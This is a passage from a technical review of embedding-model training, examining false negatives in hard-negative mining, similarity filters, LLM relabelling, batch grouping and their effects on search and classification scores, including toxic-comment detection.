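Later studies replaced the human readers with language models. In *NV-Retriever* (2024), Moreira, Osmulski and colleagues searched for hard negatives without any filter and asked Llama 3.1 70B which were relevant to the question. It marked 38.8% as relevant in Natural Questions, a set of Google searches, and 47% in Stack Exchange.

*Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), also listed as *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons*, instead counts the training questions that have at least one false negative. In its table, the share is 67% for MS MARCO, 33% for Natural Questions and 3% for SciDocsRR, a set about scientific papers. (The paper's text gives 56% for MS MARCO.) Most affected questions had only one false negative, and an MS MARCO question has 25 hard negatives on average, so only a few percent of the negatives could be wrong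 even if two thirds of the questions are affected.

The number of false negatives found also depends on which language model judges them. *ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models of three sizes on the same task, with up to ten hard negatives per question. The largest, Qwen3-32B, reclassified an average of 1.6 negatives per question as positives, and the smallest, Qwen3-8B, reclassified 3.1. The smaller model agreed less with human readers, so its higher count is probably less accurate.

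### The 95% rule

Running a cross-encoder or a language model on every candidate is expensive. Moreira and colleagues devised a cheaper filter that uses only similarity scores:

1. A finished embedding model, the "teacher", searches for the passages most similar to the question, leaving out the labelled positive.
2. The program takes the teacher's score for the labelled positive and multiplies it by 0.95.
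3. It drops every candidate whose score is not below this limit.
4. The highest-scoring candidates that remain, usually four in their tests, become the hard negatives.

In the help-desk example, the positive scored 0.80, so the limit is 95% of that, or 0.76. The "forgot password" answer scored 0.75, so it stays in training as a negative. A variant of the rule instead subtracts 0.05 from the positive's score, which lowers the limit to 0.75 and drops the answer because its score equals the limit.

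They compared these rules with simpler ones, first on three question-answering test sets with a 334-million-parameter model, then on 15 test sets with a 7-billion-parameter model. They measured nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant passages rank near the top of the first ten results. Scores here are out of 100, so one point is 0.01 on the original scale.

| Filter | Three test sets, small model | 15 test sets, large model |
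|---|---|---|
| None | 54.07 | 51.44 |
| Skip the ten highest-ranked candidates | 56.95 | 54.66 |
| Drop candidates above a score of 0.7 | 57.59 | 55.81 |
| Drop candidates less than 0.05 below the positive | 58.35 | 59.77 |
| Drop candidates above 95% of the positive's score | 58.56 | 60.55 |

Filtering clearly helped, but the difference between the last two rules may be noise. Another table in the paper lists 58.10 for what appears to be the same set-up that scored 58.56 here, and that 0.46-point difference is larger than the difference between the two rules on the small model. Random negatives scored 52.48, so unfiltered hard negatives were better than random ones in this experiment, unlike in RocketQA.

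The large model's gain varied widely across test sets. On NFCorpus, a medical search set, the score rose from 13.1 to 44.8. On TREC-COVID, a set of research articles about the pandemic, it rose from 54.2 to 86.5. These two sets account for almost half of the total gain across all 15. On ArguAna, SciFact and several others, the gain was four points or less. An average score can therefore hide a topic on which the unfiltered model mostly fails. This is the pattern one would expect if false negatives cause blind spots, but it isn't proof, because Moreira and colleagues did not check whether those medical topics had more false negatives in training.

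The filter also leaves some false negatives in place. By the language model's count, it reduced them by 57% in Natural Questions and 50% in Stack Exchange, so roughly 17% and 24% of the negatives were still false. Like RocketQA's filter, it also makes the remaining negatives easier, and the tests can't separate the effect of easier negatives from the effect of removing correct answers mislabeled as negatives.

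The best percentage also depends on the teacher's scale. If the positive scores 0.80, a 95% cutoff drops every candidate negative that scores 0.76 or higher. With SBERT-all as the teacher, this removes the top 6% of the range between a random text's score and the positive's. With ST5-Base, it removes the top half of that range, because random pairs already score 0.721 on average.

### Relabelling with a language model

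Thakur and colleagues objected that the 95% rule treats every question alike, although the scores of right answers vary between questions. They had language models check the hard negatives in the BGE collection, which many developers use to train search models.

The researchers first tested the collection's datasets by leaving out one at a time, and found that some made the model worse. Without ELI5, a set of long answers to everyday questions, the average score over 14 test sets rose from 51.9 to 52.5. They then removed eight of the 15 datasets, which reduced the training pairs from 1.6 million to 680,000 and raised the average to 52.9. The seven they kept were MS MARCO, HotpotQA, Natural Questions, FEVER, SciDocsRR, FiQA and ArguAna.

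The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to compare each question's labelled positives with up to 25 hard negatives and flag any negatives that also answered the question. They rechecked the flagged cases with GPT-4o, which is more accurate and more expensive. They tried three ways of handling the confirmed false negatives: deleting the whole training example, deleting only the false negatives, and relabelling the false negatives as positives. They tested the resulting models on 16 datasets from BEIR, a standard search benchmark, and on five specialised subjects from AIR-Bench, a benchmark generated by language models.

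| Training data | BEIR, E5-base | BEIR, Qwen2.5-7B | AIR-Bench, E5-base | AIR-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50.8 | 50.4 | 36.8 | 34.8 |
| Affected examples deleted | 50.6 | not tested | 36.4 | not tested |
| Only false negatives deleted | 51.1 | 50.2 | 37.4 | 34.8 |
| False negatives relabelled | 51.5 | 51.8 | 38.6 | 36.5 |

Relabelling improved the two models by 0.7 and 1.4 points on BEIR and by 1.8 and 1.7 on AIR-Bench. Deleting the false negatives (third row), which only stops the training from pushing right answers away, changed the BEIR scores by +0.3 and −0.2 and the AIR-Bench scores by +0.6 and 0.0. The original false negatives therefore did little measurable harm to the average scores, and most of the benefit of relabelling seems to come from the new positives, which teach the model that a question can have several different right answers.

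Scores on some individual test sets again changed more than the averages. With E5-base, relabelling raised the score on Robust04, a news collection, from 44.2 to 49.7, but lowered it on Climate-FEVER, a set of claims about climate change, from 39.1 to 36.7.

Choi and colleagues used the same seven datasets to compare several remedies. In their own method, a language model copies the sentence that answers the question from each passage, if there is one, and then ranks these answers. The method relabels a hard negative as a positive if its answer ranks above the labelled positive's, removes it from training if its answer ranks lower, and keeps it as a negative if it has no answer. E5-base trained this way scored 52.1 on BEIR, compared with 51.5 for the relabelling method of Thakur and colleagues and 51.1 for the 95% rule.

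Choi and colleagues evidently reused Thakur and colleagues' scores for unchanged data instead of training the baseline again, since the scores match to three decimal places on all 16 test sets. A gain of 1.3 points might therefore partly reflect differences between the two laboratories. The scores for relabelling alone also match a column in the earlier paper on all 16 sets, but that column reports results for *deleting* the false negatives that GPT-4o-mini flagged. This looks like a copying error, so the comparison can't show how much of ARHN's gain comes from relabelling.

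Correcting errors with a poor judge can be worse than leaving them in the data. With Qwen3-8B as the judge instead of Qwen3-32B, the score fell to 50.1, below the 50.8 for unchanged data.

### Nine points or a third of a point

The 95% rule improved results by nine points in the NVIDIA experiment by Moreira and colleagues and by 0.3 points in the test by Choi and colleagues. The gains most likely differed because the two experiments started from different negatives. NVIDIA's unfiltered baseline used as negatives the passages that a strong model ranked highest, and in two of its datasets 39% to 47% of these were false negatives. The BGE collection, which Choi and colleagues used, has longer lists with a smaller share of false negatives, so a filter has less to remove. The base models and the models that scored the candidates also differed.

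If this explanation is right, the harm depends mainly on how carefully a developer collects hard negatives. Using the closest passages as negatives without checking them can ruin a model's performance on some topics. The amount of contamination in the BGE collection has a small effect on average.

These experiments on mined negatives also don't correct false negatives among the in-batch negatives. Constantinides, Lin and Patel (2025), in *Towards Building General Purpose Embedding Models for Industry 4.0 Agents*, tested in-batch negatives on data where many items can match one query. Their models match industrial machines with sensors, faults and parts. In the task of finding sensors for a machine, the average query has 12.6 right answers among 53 items, so nearly a quarter of randomly chosen items would match. Training with in-batch negatives did worse than training on pairs labeled as matching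 or not matching. They attribute this to false negatives, which is plausible, but they also changed the loss function, and the sensor task had only ten queries.

All the text experiments in this section measured search quality on ordinary subjects such as medicine, finance and news. They did not measure missed detections or the similarity between reworded harmful requests. The scores may also understate how much cleaner data improves search, because test sets, like training data, contain right answers that are not labelled, and ranking one of them first does not improve a model's score.

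### Filters in recent models

Developers have adopted similarity filters widely, often without testing what they contribute. In *Nemotron ColEmbed V2*, Moreira, Ak and colleagues (2026) describe models that find document pages from their images. They apply the 95% rule and train with two hard negatives per example and a batch size of one, so the hard negatives supply much of the contrast and their quality should matter a lot. Their *ablations*, tests that change one part of a recipe at a time, cover how the model compares a query with a page and the size of its embeddings. They also measured the gain from merging several trained models, but report no run without the filter.

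*RzenEmbed* also leaves its false-negative filter out of its published ablations, which cover changes to the classification data, temperature, prompt and dataset mix. The filter uses a threshold of 0.95, a much looser condition than 95% of the positive's own score. The recipe also gives extra weight to negatives close to the anchor. A false negative that the filter misses at a similarity of 0.75 to the anchor gets about 140 times the extra weight of a negative at 0.20, so the filter's mistakes could significantly harm training.

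*RzenEmbed* was trained partly on HatefulMemes, which has only two classes. The developers recognised that such sets produce many false negatives and changed how they fill their batches. They report average scores for images, videos and documents, which don't show whether the model got better at recognising hateful memes.

*Douyin Multimodal Embedding Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes a filter based on similarity to the positive. *Factorized MLLM Embeddings for Composed Image Retrieval* (2026) uses a more conservative one, which drops a candidate image only if its similarity to the correct image exceeds 0.99. This removed 743 of 58,219 pairs (about 1.3%) in one dataset and 277 of 56,776 (about 0.5%) in another. A threshold this high removes near-duplicates and almost nothing else. If applied to text, it would miss most correct answers that are worded differently from the positive.

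### Look-alikes with the opposite label

A similarity filter can't distinguish a true match from a close look-alike, which may be a serious weakness when training a detector. Suppose a developer wants requests with the same safety label to be close together. The anchor is "How do I kill a Python process?" and its positive, "How do I stop a running Python script?", scores 0.80. Two candidate negatives score 0.78: "How do I terminate a Python job?" and "How do I kill a person?" The 95% rule drops both. It is right to drop the first, which is a false negative, but the second is the one most useful for training the detector.

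The values are invented, and the harm to detectors is inferred from how the filter works; the experiments above did not test it with safety labels. Thakur and colleagues measured a related problem in search. They checked whether the hard negatives scored highest by six *rerankers*, models that score a question and a passage together, were the ones GPT-4o had identified as false negatives. The best reranker agreed with GPT-4o about 53% of the time on financial questions, 64% on HotpotQA and 88% on SciDocsRR. If a developer had deleted as many top-scoring passages as there were false negatives, nearly half of the passages deleted from the financial set would have been useful hard negatives by GPT-4o's judgement.

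Some developers use labels or facts to decide which candidates to drop. *TabEmbed* (2026) describes a model for tabular data whose training keeps candidates very similar to the query as negatives if they break the search condition or belong to a different class. *Beyond Visual Similarity* (2026) starts with the 50 images closest to a query and removes those that appear to show the same entity. It treats similar images of different entities as particularly informative. A developer with safety labels could similarly keep "kill a person" as a negative if the anchor has a different label.

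When there are no labels, a language model can do part of this work. It can distinguish the Python question from the question about killing a person despite the words they share, so relabelling avoids some of the deletions that a similarity threshold would make. But the language model sometimes makes the same mistake as the threshold. For a training question about which of two named magazines is about food, GPT-4o labelled passages about other food magazines as correct answers. Relabelling such a passage as a positive removes a useful negative and also causes training to pull the passage's embedding toward the anchor's.

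Human readers often disagreed with the language-model judges. Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human readers on 670 pairs and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.39, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Choi and colleagues found a kappa of 0.37 for their best judge on 500 pairs. Both teams chose questions for which a language model had already found a false negative, so these samples may be harder than average.

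Even a perfect judge would mislabel pairs if its instructions set the wrong standard. The judges in these studies decided whether a passage answers a question, and by that standard the two requests in the bullying pair do not match. For a detector's training data, the judge would have to decide whether both requests deserve the same verdict. Thakur and colleagues left ArguAna's labels unchanged for a similar reason. In that dataset, the right match for an argument is a counterargument, and their instructions didn't suit that task.

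## Training experiments that change which examples meet in a batch

Changing how batches are built changes which examples a model compares, whereas relabelling a pair changes what the model learns from that comparison. Developers choose the batch size, whether a batch may mix several sources or tasks, and whether to group similar examples on purpose. Published recipes often change two of these at once, so readers can't tell from a better score which change helped.

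### Batch size

In a larger random batch, each anchor has more negatives, and they are more likely to include a close one. Thirukovalluru, Meng and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Breaking the Batch Barrier (B3) of Contrastive Learning via Smart Batch Mining*. They trained Qwen2-VL, a two-billion-parameter model that takes images and text as input, at batch sizes from 32 to 1,024. At each size, they compared random batches with batches of similar examples, using two passes through the data in every run. They tested the trained models on MMEB, a benchmark of 36 tasks scored by accuracy.

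At a batch size of 1,024, models trained on random batches scored 65.35 and those trained on grouped batches scored 67.87. At small batch sizes, random batching fell more than 14 points behind. Grouped batching presumably scored no higher at those sizes than at 1,024, so random batching must have scored below 54 and gained at least 11 points from the larger batches.

The benefit of larger batches seems to fade beyond a few thousand examples. In *Linq-Embed-Mistral Technical Report*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2024) increased the batch size from 2,048 to 8,192 and found no significant change, though they give no scores. They were fine-tuning a model that was already good at search, and each anchor had a mined hard negative, so extra random negatives probably added little.

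Rare topics could still benefit without raising the average score, because a benchmark of common subjects would not measure the improvement. For a topic that makes up 0.01% of the data, this increase raises the chance that an anchor's batch contains another example of the topic from 19% to 56%.

### Grouping similar examples

Grouping supplies close negatives without a large batch. The method of Thirukovalluru and colleagues, called B3, prepares the batches before training starts:

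1. A teacher model ranks all the positives in a dataset by their similarity to each query.
2. For each query, the program skips the top-ranked positives, which are likely to be false negatives, and keeps the next 100. It skips 30 for search tasks and 70 for questions about images. For classification it removes only the correct label.
3. The program builds a graph that links each example to the 100 it kept.
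4. A graph-partitioning algorithm, METIS, divides the graph into communities of a set size while cutting as few links as possible.
5. Each batch combines several communities picked at random. A batch of 512 might hold 16 communities of 32 examples.

The justification starts from the loss that the model would have if it compared each query with all *N* examples in the dataset. For query *i*, the batch loss falls short of this full loss by

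$$\log\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{j\in B_i}\exp(s_{ij})}$$

where *sᵢⱼ* is the similarity between query *i* and positive *j*, *Bᵢ* is the batch that contains the query, and the temperature is left out for simplicity. The top of the fraction is the same however the developer forms the batches. The bottom grows when the batch contains the candidates most similar to the query, so grouping brings the batch loss closer to the full one. The full loss also counts every false negative in the dataset, however, which is why B3 has to skip the top ranks.

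| Batches of 1,024 | Search | Classification | All 36 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 66.33 | 66.47 | 65.35 |
| Random, plus five hard negatives per example | 68.63 | 66.99 | 67.14 |
| Grouped (B3) | 70.55 | 66.89 | 67.87 |
| Grouped, plus five hard negatives per example | 70.85 | 67.00 | 68.10 |

The random and grouped runs used the same model, data and amount of computation, so this is good evidence that the batches caused the difference. Grouping alone beat random batches with five hard negatives, with half the training compute. But grouping improved search by 4.2 points and classification by only 0.4. Adding instructions to the positives to tell the model what kind of answer it is embedding raised classification from 62.81 to 66.47, almost nine times the gain from grouping.

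Grouping examples affected B3's score more than the size of the groups or the choice of teacher model did. With batches of 512, B3 scored 67.40 with communities of 8 examples, 67.58 with communities of 32 and 67.28 with communities of 512. Replacing the two-billion-parameter teacher with a seven-billion-parameter one changed the score by 0.01.

B3 could help a detector because it groups texts that the teacher scores as similar, including those it wrongly scores as similar. If the teacher places the two "kill" questions close together, they could land in the same batch, and the loss would then separate them. But B3 builds a separate graph for each training dataset, so it never links a programming question in one dataset to a violent request in another. Like the 95% rule, skipping the top 30 also discards close look-alikes along with paraphrases.

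*Contextual Document Embeddings* (Morris and Rush, 2025) groups text more tightly. Morris and Rush embed every query and document with an existing model, GTR, and cluster the query-document pairs with *k*-means, putting two pairs together when each pair's query is close to the other's document. They then split or merge the clusters into batches of equal size, so nearly every negative comes from the anchor's neighbourhood.

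This makes false negatives much more likely. Morris and Rush remove them with a second embedding model, which scores every document in the batch against the query. If a document scores higher than the query's own document by a set margin, they leave it out of the loss. They say the filter probably drops some true negatives too, but they found it critical to accuracy.

In their small-scale test, a six-layer model trained on random batches of 16,384 scored 59.9 on a shortened version of the BEIR search benchmark. The same model trained on clustered batches of 512 scored 61.7, although each anchor had 32 times fewer in-batch negatives. The clustered batches were harder, and the model picked the right document 77.7% of the time during training, compared with 90.3% for random batches.

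Morris and Rush also trained models with many combinations of batch size and cluster size. With the filter, small clusters worked best and larger batches added little. Without the filter, large batches and large clusters helped, perhaps because larger clusters contain a smaller share of false negatives. The best batch and cluster sizes therefore depend on whether the developer has first removed the false negatives. Training on small clusters without the filter could produce a worse model than training on random batches.

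Coarse clusters have a much smaller effect. Merrick (2024), in *Embedding And Clustering Your Data Can Improve Contrastive Pretraining*, divided the half-million labelled pairs of MS MARCO into ten clusters and filled each batch from a single cluster. Clustering by passage raised the average score over 15 search test sets from 39.23 to 39.50, and clustering by query raised it to 39.28. With passage clusters, scores rose by 1.1 points on financial questions and fell by about two on scientific claims. In some clusters, the examples were no more similar to each other than in the dataset as a whole, which may explain why the average changed so little.

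### Mixing sources and tasks

A developer can get some of the effect of grouping by filling each batch from one source, because two questions from a medical forum are more alike than a medical question and a film review. Merrick reproduces an earlier experiment by the data company Snowflake, which tracked search quality on scientific papers during training. Single-source batches of about 4,000 examples led to better final search quality than mixed batches of about 16,000, and single-source batches of 16,000 did best. The advantage did not appear in the first few hundred steps, when the model was still learning to reject easy negatives.

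The best choice may differ between tasks. Romero, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond instruction-conditioning, MoTE*, built a model at Amazon with separate weights for classification, clustering, search queries and search documents, and shared weights elsewhere. They trained it in two ways on the same data, with batches of 6,144. One run used mixed batches and a temperature of 0.03 throughout. The other drew each search batch from a single dataset, mixed all of a task's datasets in each classification or clustering batch, and raised the temperature for clustering to 0.06.

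| | Mixed batches, one temperature | Batches and temperature set by task |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 46.48 | 47.52 |
| Classification | 69.00 | 69.16 |
| Clustering | 42.82 | 42.89 |
| Average over 56 datasets | 58.78 | 59.19 |

The change in temperature complicates the comparison, but its effect on search was only indirect. Search batches had a temperature of 0.03 in both runs, so the new clustering temperature could affect search only through the shared weights. Most of the one-point gain therefore probably came from the change in batches. Romero and colleagues report that the average gain of 0.41 is statistically significant, with a *p*-value of 0.0001 from Welch's *t*-test across datasets. This result is hard to believe because the test ignores which scores belong to the same dataset. The task averages alone range from 34 to 82, and with that much variation, a difference of 0.41 would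 not come close to significance.

Romero and colleagues also ran a better-controlled experiment in which only the batches changed, but they report its results only in charts. Single-source batches were better for tasks that depend on fine distinctions, such as telling apart two news sentences about the same company's share price. Mixed batches had the best overall average and were better for classification and clustering. They argue that this is because sorting texts into broad categories requires negatives from a wide range of subjects.

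False negatives could explain part of this reversal, since they are very common in single-source batches for tasks with few classes, and mixing several datasets dilutes them. *QZhou-Embedding Technical Report* instead describes filling every batch from one dataset, even for classification, and using a label mask to remove the false negatives. Batches are grouped by dataset rather than by task because texts in one dataset tend to share a subject area.

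Their program picks dataset *i*, which has *lᵢ* examples, with probability

$$p_i=\frac{l_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j l_j^{\alpha}}$$

If *α* is 0.5, a dataset 100 times smaller than another still fills a tenth as many batches. This could help a rare topic that has its own small dataset, since its examples would always share batches with each other, though never with ordinary requests from another dataset.

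QZhou-Embedding is trained first on search data alone, then on a mix that adds the other tasks but still draws 72% of its samples from search data. This varies the two-stage training of an earlier model, NV-Embed. In August 2025, QZhou-Embedding led both the English and Chinese leaderboards of MTEB, a broad embedding benchmark. Its developers did not publish a run with mixed batches, so its rank does not show whether single-dataset batches helped.

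Choi and colleagues at Linq trained on single-task batches for one pass through the data, then on mixed-task batches for a few steps at the end. They were concerned that a model updated on one task at a time would partly forget the others. They report that performance declined when the mixed phase lasted more than 20 steps, or about 42,000 examples at their batch size, but they give no scores for this comparison.

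The mixed phase also combines tasks only across processors, since each processor still handles a single task. If each processor computes its loss separately, texts from different tasks are still never used as negatives for each other, and the only change is that each update reflects several tasks. The benefit would then not show which examples should be used as negatives for each other.

### Learning the origin instead of the meaning

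Another argument for single-source batches is that a model can use style to tell sources apart. If a batch mixes Reddit comments with abstracts of scientific papers, the model can reject every abstract as a match for a comment without understanding either text. Merrick quotes the developers of the Nomic embedding model, who use single-source batches to stop it from learning "source-specific shortcuts".

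The most detailed evidence about shortcuts involves text written by a language model. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, learns from two kinds of hard negative. The data came from 2,000 queries in a Chinese version of MS MARCO. Each query had one positive, 15 hard negatives from a keyword search, and three that a language model wrote for that query. The paper also compares search scores on four benchmarks after training with each kind of negative alone and with both.

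| Hard negatives in training | mMARCO (Chinese) | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the keyword search | 68.82 | 55.88 | 77.15 | 56.75 |
| Written by a language model | 0.00 | 6.82 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Both | 69.31 | 55.39 | 74.33 | 53.16 |

Training on machine-written negatives alone left the model unable to search. A good explanation would be that it learned to detect machine-written text, which is enough to solve the training task when every negative is machine-written and no positive is, but is useless for ranking a collection that contains no such text. With both kinds of negative, scores fell by about three points on two benchmarks and changed by half a point on the other two.

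Zhang and colleagues tracked the mixed run step by step. At the start, the model assigned a machine-written negative 1.34 times as much softmax probability as a searched one. By the end, the machine-written negative received less than 1/200 as much as the searched one, while the searched negatives remained hard. The model had evidently learned to recognise the machine-written texts.

It is less clear that the model recognised the machine-written negatives by their style. Some drifted off the subject or avoided the question, so the model could have rejected those by their meaning. About 24% fell into clusters that contained no other kind of text. The paper also reports that the gradients from machine-written negatives stayed as large as those from searched ones, and concludes that the machine-written negatives were pulling the model in a wrong direction. This is difficult to reconcile with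 the InfoNCE derivative, by which a negative with a two-hundredth of the probability of another should get a far smaller push, unless the two kinds were measured on separate scales.

The paper's own method, CausalNeg, prompts the language model to work out why the positive answers the query and then write a negative that breaks one of those reasons. It also adds a loss term that makes the two kinds of negative harder to tell apart by their similarity scores. CausalNeg scored between 1.0 and 3.0 points higher than training with searched negatives alone. The gain shows that machine-written negatives can be useful, but because the method changes both the texts and the loss, this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from blocking the shortcut.

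A safety developer could create the same problem by accident. If the harmful requests in a training set come from real users and a language model writes their harmless counterparts, an embedding could separate the two by style. It would do well on test data made the same way but might miss a harmful request that a language model wrote.

Developers sometimes create a shortcut on purpose. Choi and colleagues at Linq describe a technique from Gecko, a Google embedding model, for data in which in-batch negatives often belong to the anchor's class. Gecko's developers gave each training example a unique ID and attached that ID to its query, positive and hard negative. The model can then reject all the other examples in the batch by their IDs, so false negatives among them have little influence. The only negative with the same ID is the example's own hard negative, which the model has to reject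 by its meaning.

### Distinctions that training seldom contrasts

A model can also fail to learn a distinction because its training data seldom requires it. Choi and colleagues found that GPT-4 rarely produced pairs such as "I like you" and "I don't like you" when they used it to generate training data. It also wrote little about abortion, and content moderation restricted what it wrote about subjects such as gun ownership. Requests for help with a crime are presumably even rarer in such data.

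Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, tested the effect of adding the missing contrast. They started with all-mpnet-base-v2, a widely used embedding model trained on a billion pairs. It rated "Global warming is real" as more similar to "Global warming is a hoax" (0.81) than to "There is no doubt that global warming is real" (0.78).

To correct this, they took 31,000 sentences and had GPT-3.5 write four negated versions and two hedged versions of each. "I will probably go to school", for instance, is a hedged version of "I will go to school". This produced 248,000 training triples, each with an original sentence as the anchor, a hedged version as the positive and a negated version as the hard negative. After training on them, the model gave the "hoax" sentence a similarity of 0.39 and the "no doubt" sentence 0.85.

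| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| NevIR (negation in search) | 8.10 | 40.56 |
| Classification | 65.07 | 69.74 |
| Search | 43.10 | 35.75 |
| Clustering | 43.69 | 36.88 |
| Average over 56 general datasets | 58.79 | 57.14 |

Each NevIR example has two contrasting queries and two documents, one matching each query. A model gets credit only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries, so random guessing scores 25%. The original model scored below that because a model that ignores negation ranks the documents in the same order for both queries and always gets one query wrong.

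The new triples improved classification, especially of positive and negative opinions, but seriously damaged search and clustering. On a smaller set of tests, triples that combined the new hedged sentences with the source dataset's original negatives left search almost unchanged (48.79, compared with 48.46 before), so extra training alone doesn't explain the damage. They also barely improved NevIR, which reached 9.83. Triples that combined the new negated sentences with the source dataset's original positives raised NevIR to 35.72 but reduced search to 30.88. The new negatives therefore seem responsible for both the NevIR gain and most of the damage to search. A passage that denies a claim is often a good search result for that claim, and this training pushed such pairs apart.

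The experiment shows that adding a contrast can teach a distinction, but not that the missing contrast caused the original weakness. Llama-3-8B, a much larger language model that reads the query and both documents together, scored 74.04 on NevIR without the triples. Some of the weakness may therefore come from the embedding model's smaller size, or from having to compress each text into one embedding before comparing them.

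### Search and classification respond differently

The experiments used different models and benchmarks, so the changes below are only roughly comparable. All are in points.

| Change to training | Search | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Similar examples grouped, with hard negatives skipped at the top (Thirukovalluru and colleagues) | +4.2 | +0.4 |
| Tight clusters with a filter, in much smaller batches (Morris and Rush) | +1.8 | not compared |
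| Ten coarse clusters (Merrick) | up to +0.3 | not tested |
| Batches and temperature set by task (Romero and colleagues) | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| Machine-written negatives mixed in (Zhang and colleagues) | −3.6 to +0.5 | not tested |
| Negation triples added (Truong and colleagues) | −7.4 | +4.7 |

Rearranging existing data changed classification scores by less than half a point in both studies that measured them, a difference that could be noise. Adding pairs that contrast a neglected distinction changed classification scores by almost five points and moved search scores in the opposite direction. A developer who chooses an embedding model by its search score could therefore pick the worse one for a classifier.

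The negation triples also reduced the clustering score by 6.8 points, meaning texts on the same subject grouped together less well. That could make nearest-example lookup worse even while a classifier improved.

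## Training experiments scored on classification, including toxic comments

Rearranging batches barely changed classification scores in the experiments above, but removing in-batch negatives changed them a lot in one experiment. *NV-Embed* (Lee, Roy and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2024) trained a general embedding model with and without in-batch negatives, on data that included 50,000 comments labelled toxic or not toxic. Of the published experiments on general embedding models, this one comes closest to testing whether false negative pairs make a detector worse.

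### In-batch negatives on and off

NV-Embed starts from Mistral 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. Each training batch has 128 anchors, each with one positive and seven hard negatives. The researchers tested each version on the 56 MTEB tasks. MTEB scores classification by fitting a simple classifier to the frozen embeddings.

| Training | Search | Classification | Clustering | All 56 tasks |
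|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data at once, in-batch negatives on | 61.25 | 86.60 | 57.67 | 70.83 |
| All data at once, in-batch negatives off | 61.37 | 90.20 | 58.31 | 71.94 |
| Search data with them, then all data without | 62.65 | 90.37 | 58.46 | 72.31 |
| All data without them, then search data with | 61.91 | 90.26 | 58.22 | 71.85 |

Using in-batch negatives on all the data lowered the classification score by 3.6 points and left the search score almost unchanged. The paper reports one run per version, but the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, because its other ablations of the final model all scored between 89.2 and 90.7 on classification. Those ablations changed the hard negatives, the training data and the label format.

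The run in the last row started from the model trained without in-batch negatives and added a round of search training with them. Classification stayed at 90.3, so in-batch negatives seem to hurt classification only when developers use them on classification data. This is reassuring for people who build detectors on models trained mostly for search.

The effect on toxic comment classification is unknown because the paper lists scores for ToxicConversations, one of the 12 classification tasks, only for the two released models (92.60 and 92.74). An average fall of 3.6 points across the 12 tasks could include a ten-point fall on toxic comments or no fall at all. The training data also included examples from all 12 tasks, so the result applies to a model already trained on thousands of labelled toxic comments.

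In another ablation, choosing hard negatives by the 95% rule raised the search score from 59.22 to 61.52, while the classification score fell from 90.71 to 90.31.

### Copies of a label and different texts with the same label

Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of labels in many classification tasks, which leads to many false negative pairs in each batch. Whether these pairs push harmful texts apart depends on what the positives are.

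For tasks with two labels, including toxic comments, the positive is the text of the label itself. The anchor is a comment, and the candidates are phrases such as "toxic" and "not toxic". Suppose that a batch contains *n* copies of the anchor's own label, counting the positive, and *m* copies of the other label. Let *g* be the gap between the anchor's similarity to its own label and its similarity to the other. The InfoNCE loss is then

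$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{n\,e^{s_+/\tau}+m\,e^{s_-/\tau}}=\log\big(n+m\,e^{-g/\tau}\big)$$

where *s₊* is the similarity to the right label and *s₋* the similarity to the wrong one. Training widens the gap with a force of

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial g}=\frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{m\,e^{-g/\tau}}{n+m\,e^{-g/\tau}}$$

This is positive for every *n*, so the pull on the positive always outweighs the pushes on its copies, which have the same embedding. The copies weaken the comment's pull toward its own label by a factor of up to *n*, but never reverse it. The values below are for a temperature of 0.05.

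| Gap between the labels | 64 copies of each label | Extra copies of the right label removed | No in-batch negatives, seven copies of the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 19.7 | 17.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 17.9 | 9.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 2.7 | 0.34 |

With 64 copies of each label, training nearly stops once the gap reaches 0.3. Anchors that the model already handles well then contribute little, and the two classes may end up closer together than they would otherwise. This format never uses two toxic comments as candidates for each other. Training pulls both toward the same phrase, so it has no direct way to push them apart.

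For tasks with many labels (five classification datasets and all 11 clustering datasets), NV-Embed instead uses another example from the same class as the positive. If the anchor is an angry tweet, its positive might be a second angry tweet, with a third elsewhere in the batch. The second and third tweets have different embeddings, so the loss pushes the anchor away from the third. Since the positives come from the whole class at random, the anchor and the third tweet can be a positive pair in a later batch. Awasthi and colleagues proved that collisions of this kind do no harm at the optimum if the classes are equally common.

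Clustering fell by only 0.64 points, although all of its data uses this format. If pushing apart different texts from the same category were the main problem, clustering should have fallen most. However, two such texts probably rarely appeared in the same batch. NV-Embed's batches mix all tasks, and a clustering dataset supplies at most two or three examples to a typical batch, usually from different categories.

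Mixed batches also cast some doubt on the explanation for two-label tasks. Toxic comments make up 50,000 of roughly 2.6 million training examples, so a comment shares its batch with two or three others on average. If half of those have its label, *n* is about 2 and the pull weakens by half at most. That seems too little to explain a 3.6-point drop, though several sentiment datasets may share label words, which would add copies. A mixed batch can also contain labels from other tasks that fit the anchor. For an abusive comment, the loss might treat "negative", a label from a film review dataset, as a wrong answer and push the two apart. They would then be a false negative pair made up of different texts.

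The experiment supports the claim that a training choice can lower classification accuracy, and the run with the reversed order suggests that the drop comes from the classification data. Scores for each task would help to identify the mechanism. If the copying explanation is right, scores should fall a lot on the two-label tasks and hardly at all on Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions with 77 labels.

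### How newer models avoid the problem

Developers of later models mostly accept this explanation and design their training accordingly. *Gemini Embedding* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model trained with a mask that drops an in-batch candidate if it is identical to the anchor's positive or comes from an identical query. In the algebra above, this sets *n* to 1. Google needs the mask more than NVIDIA did because it fills each fine-tuning batch from a single dataset. Without the mask, an anchor in a batch of 512 from a balanced two-label dataset would have about 255 extra copies of its own label among its candidates.

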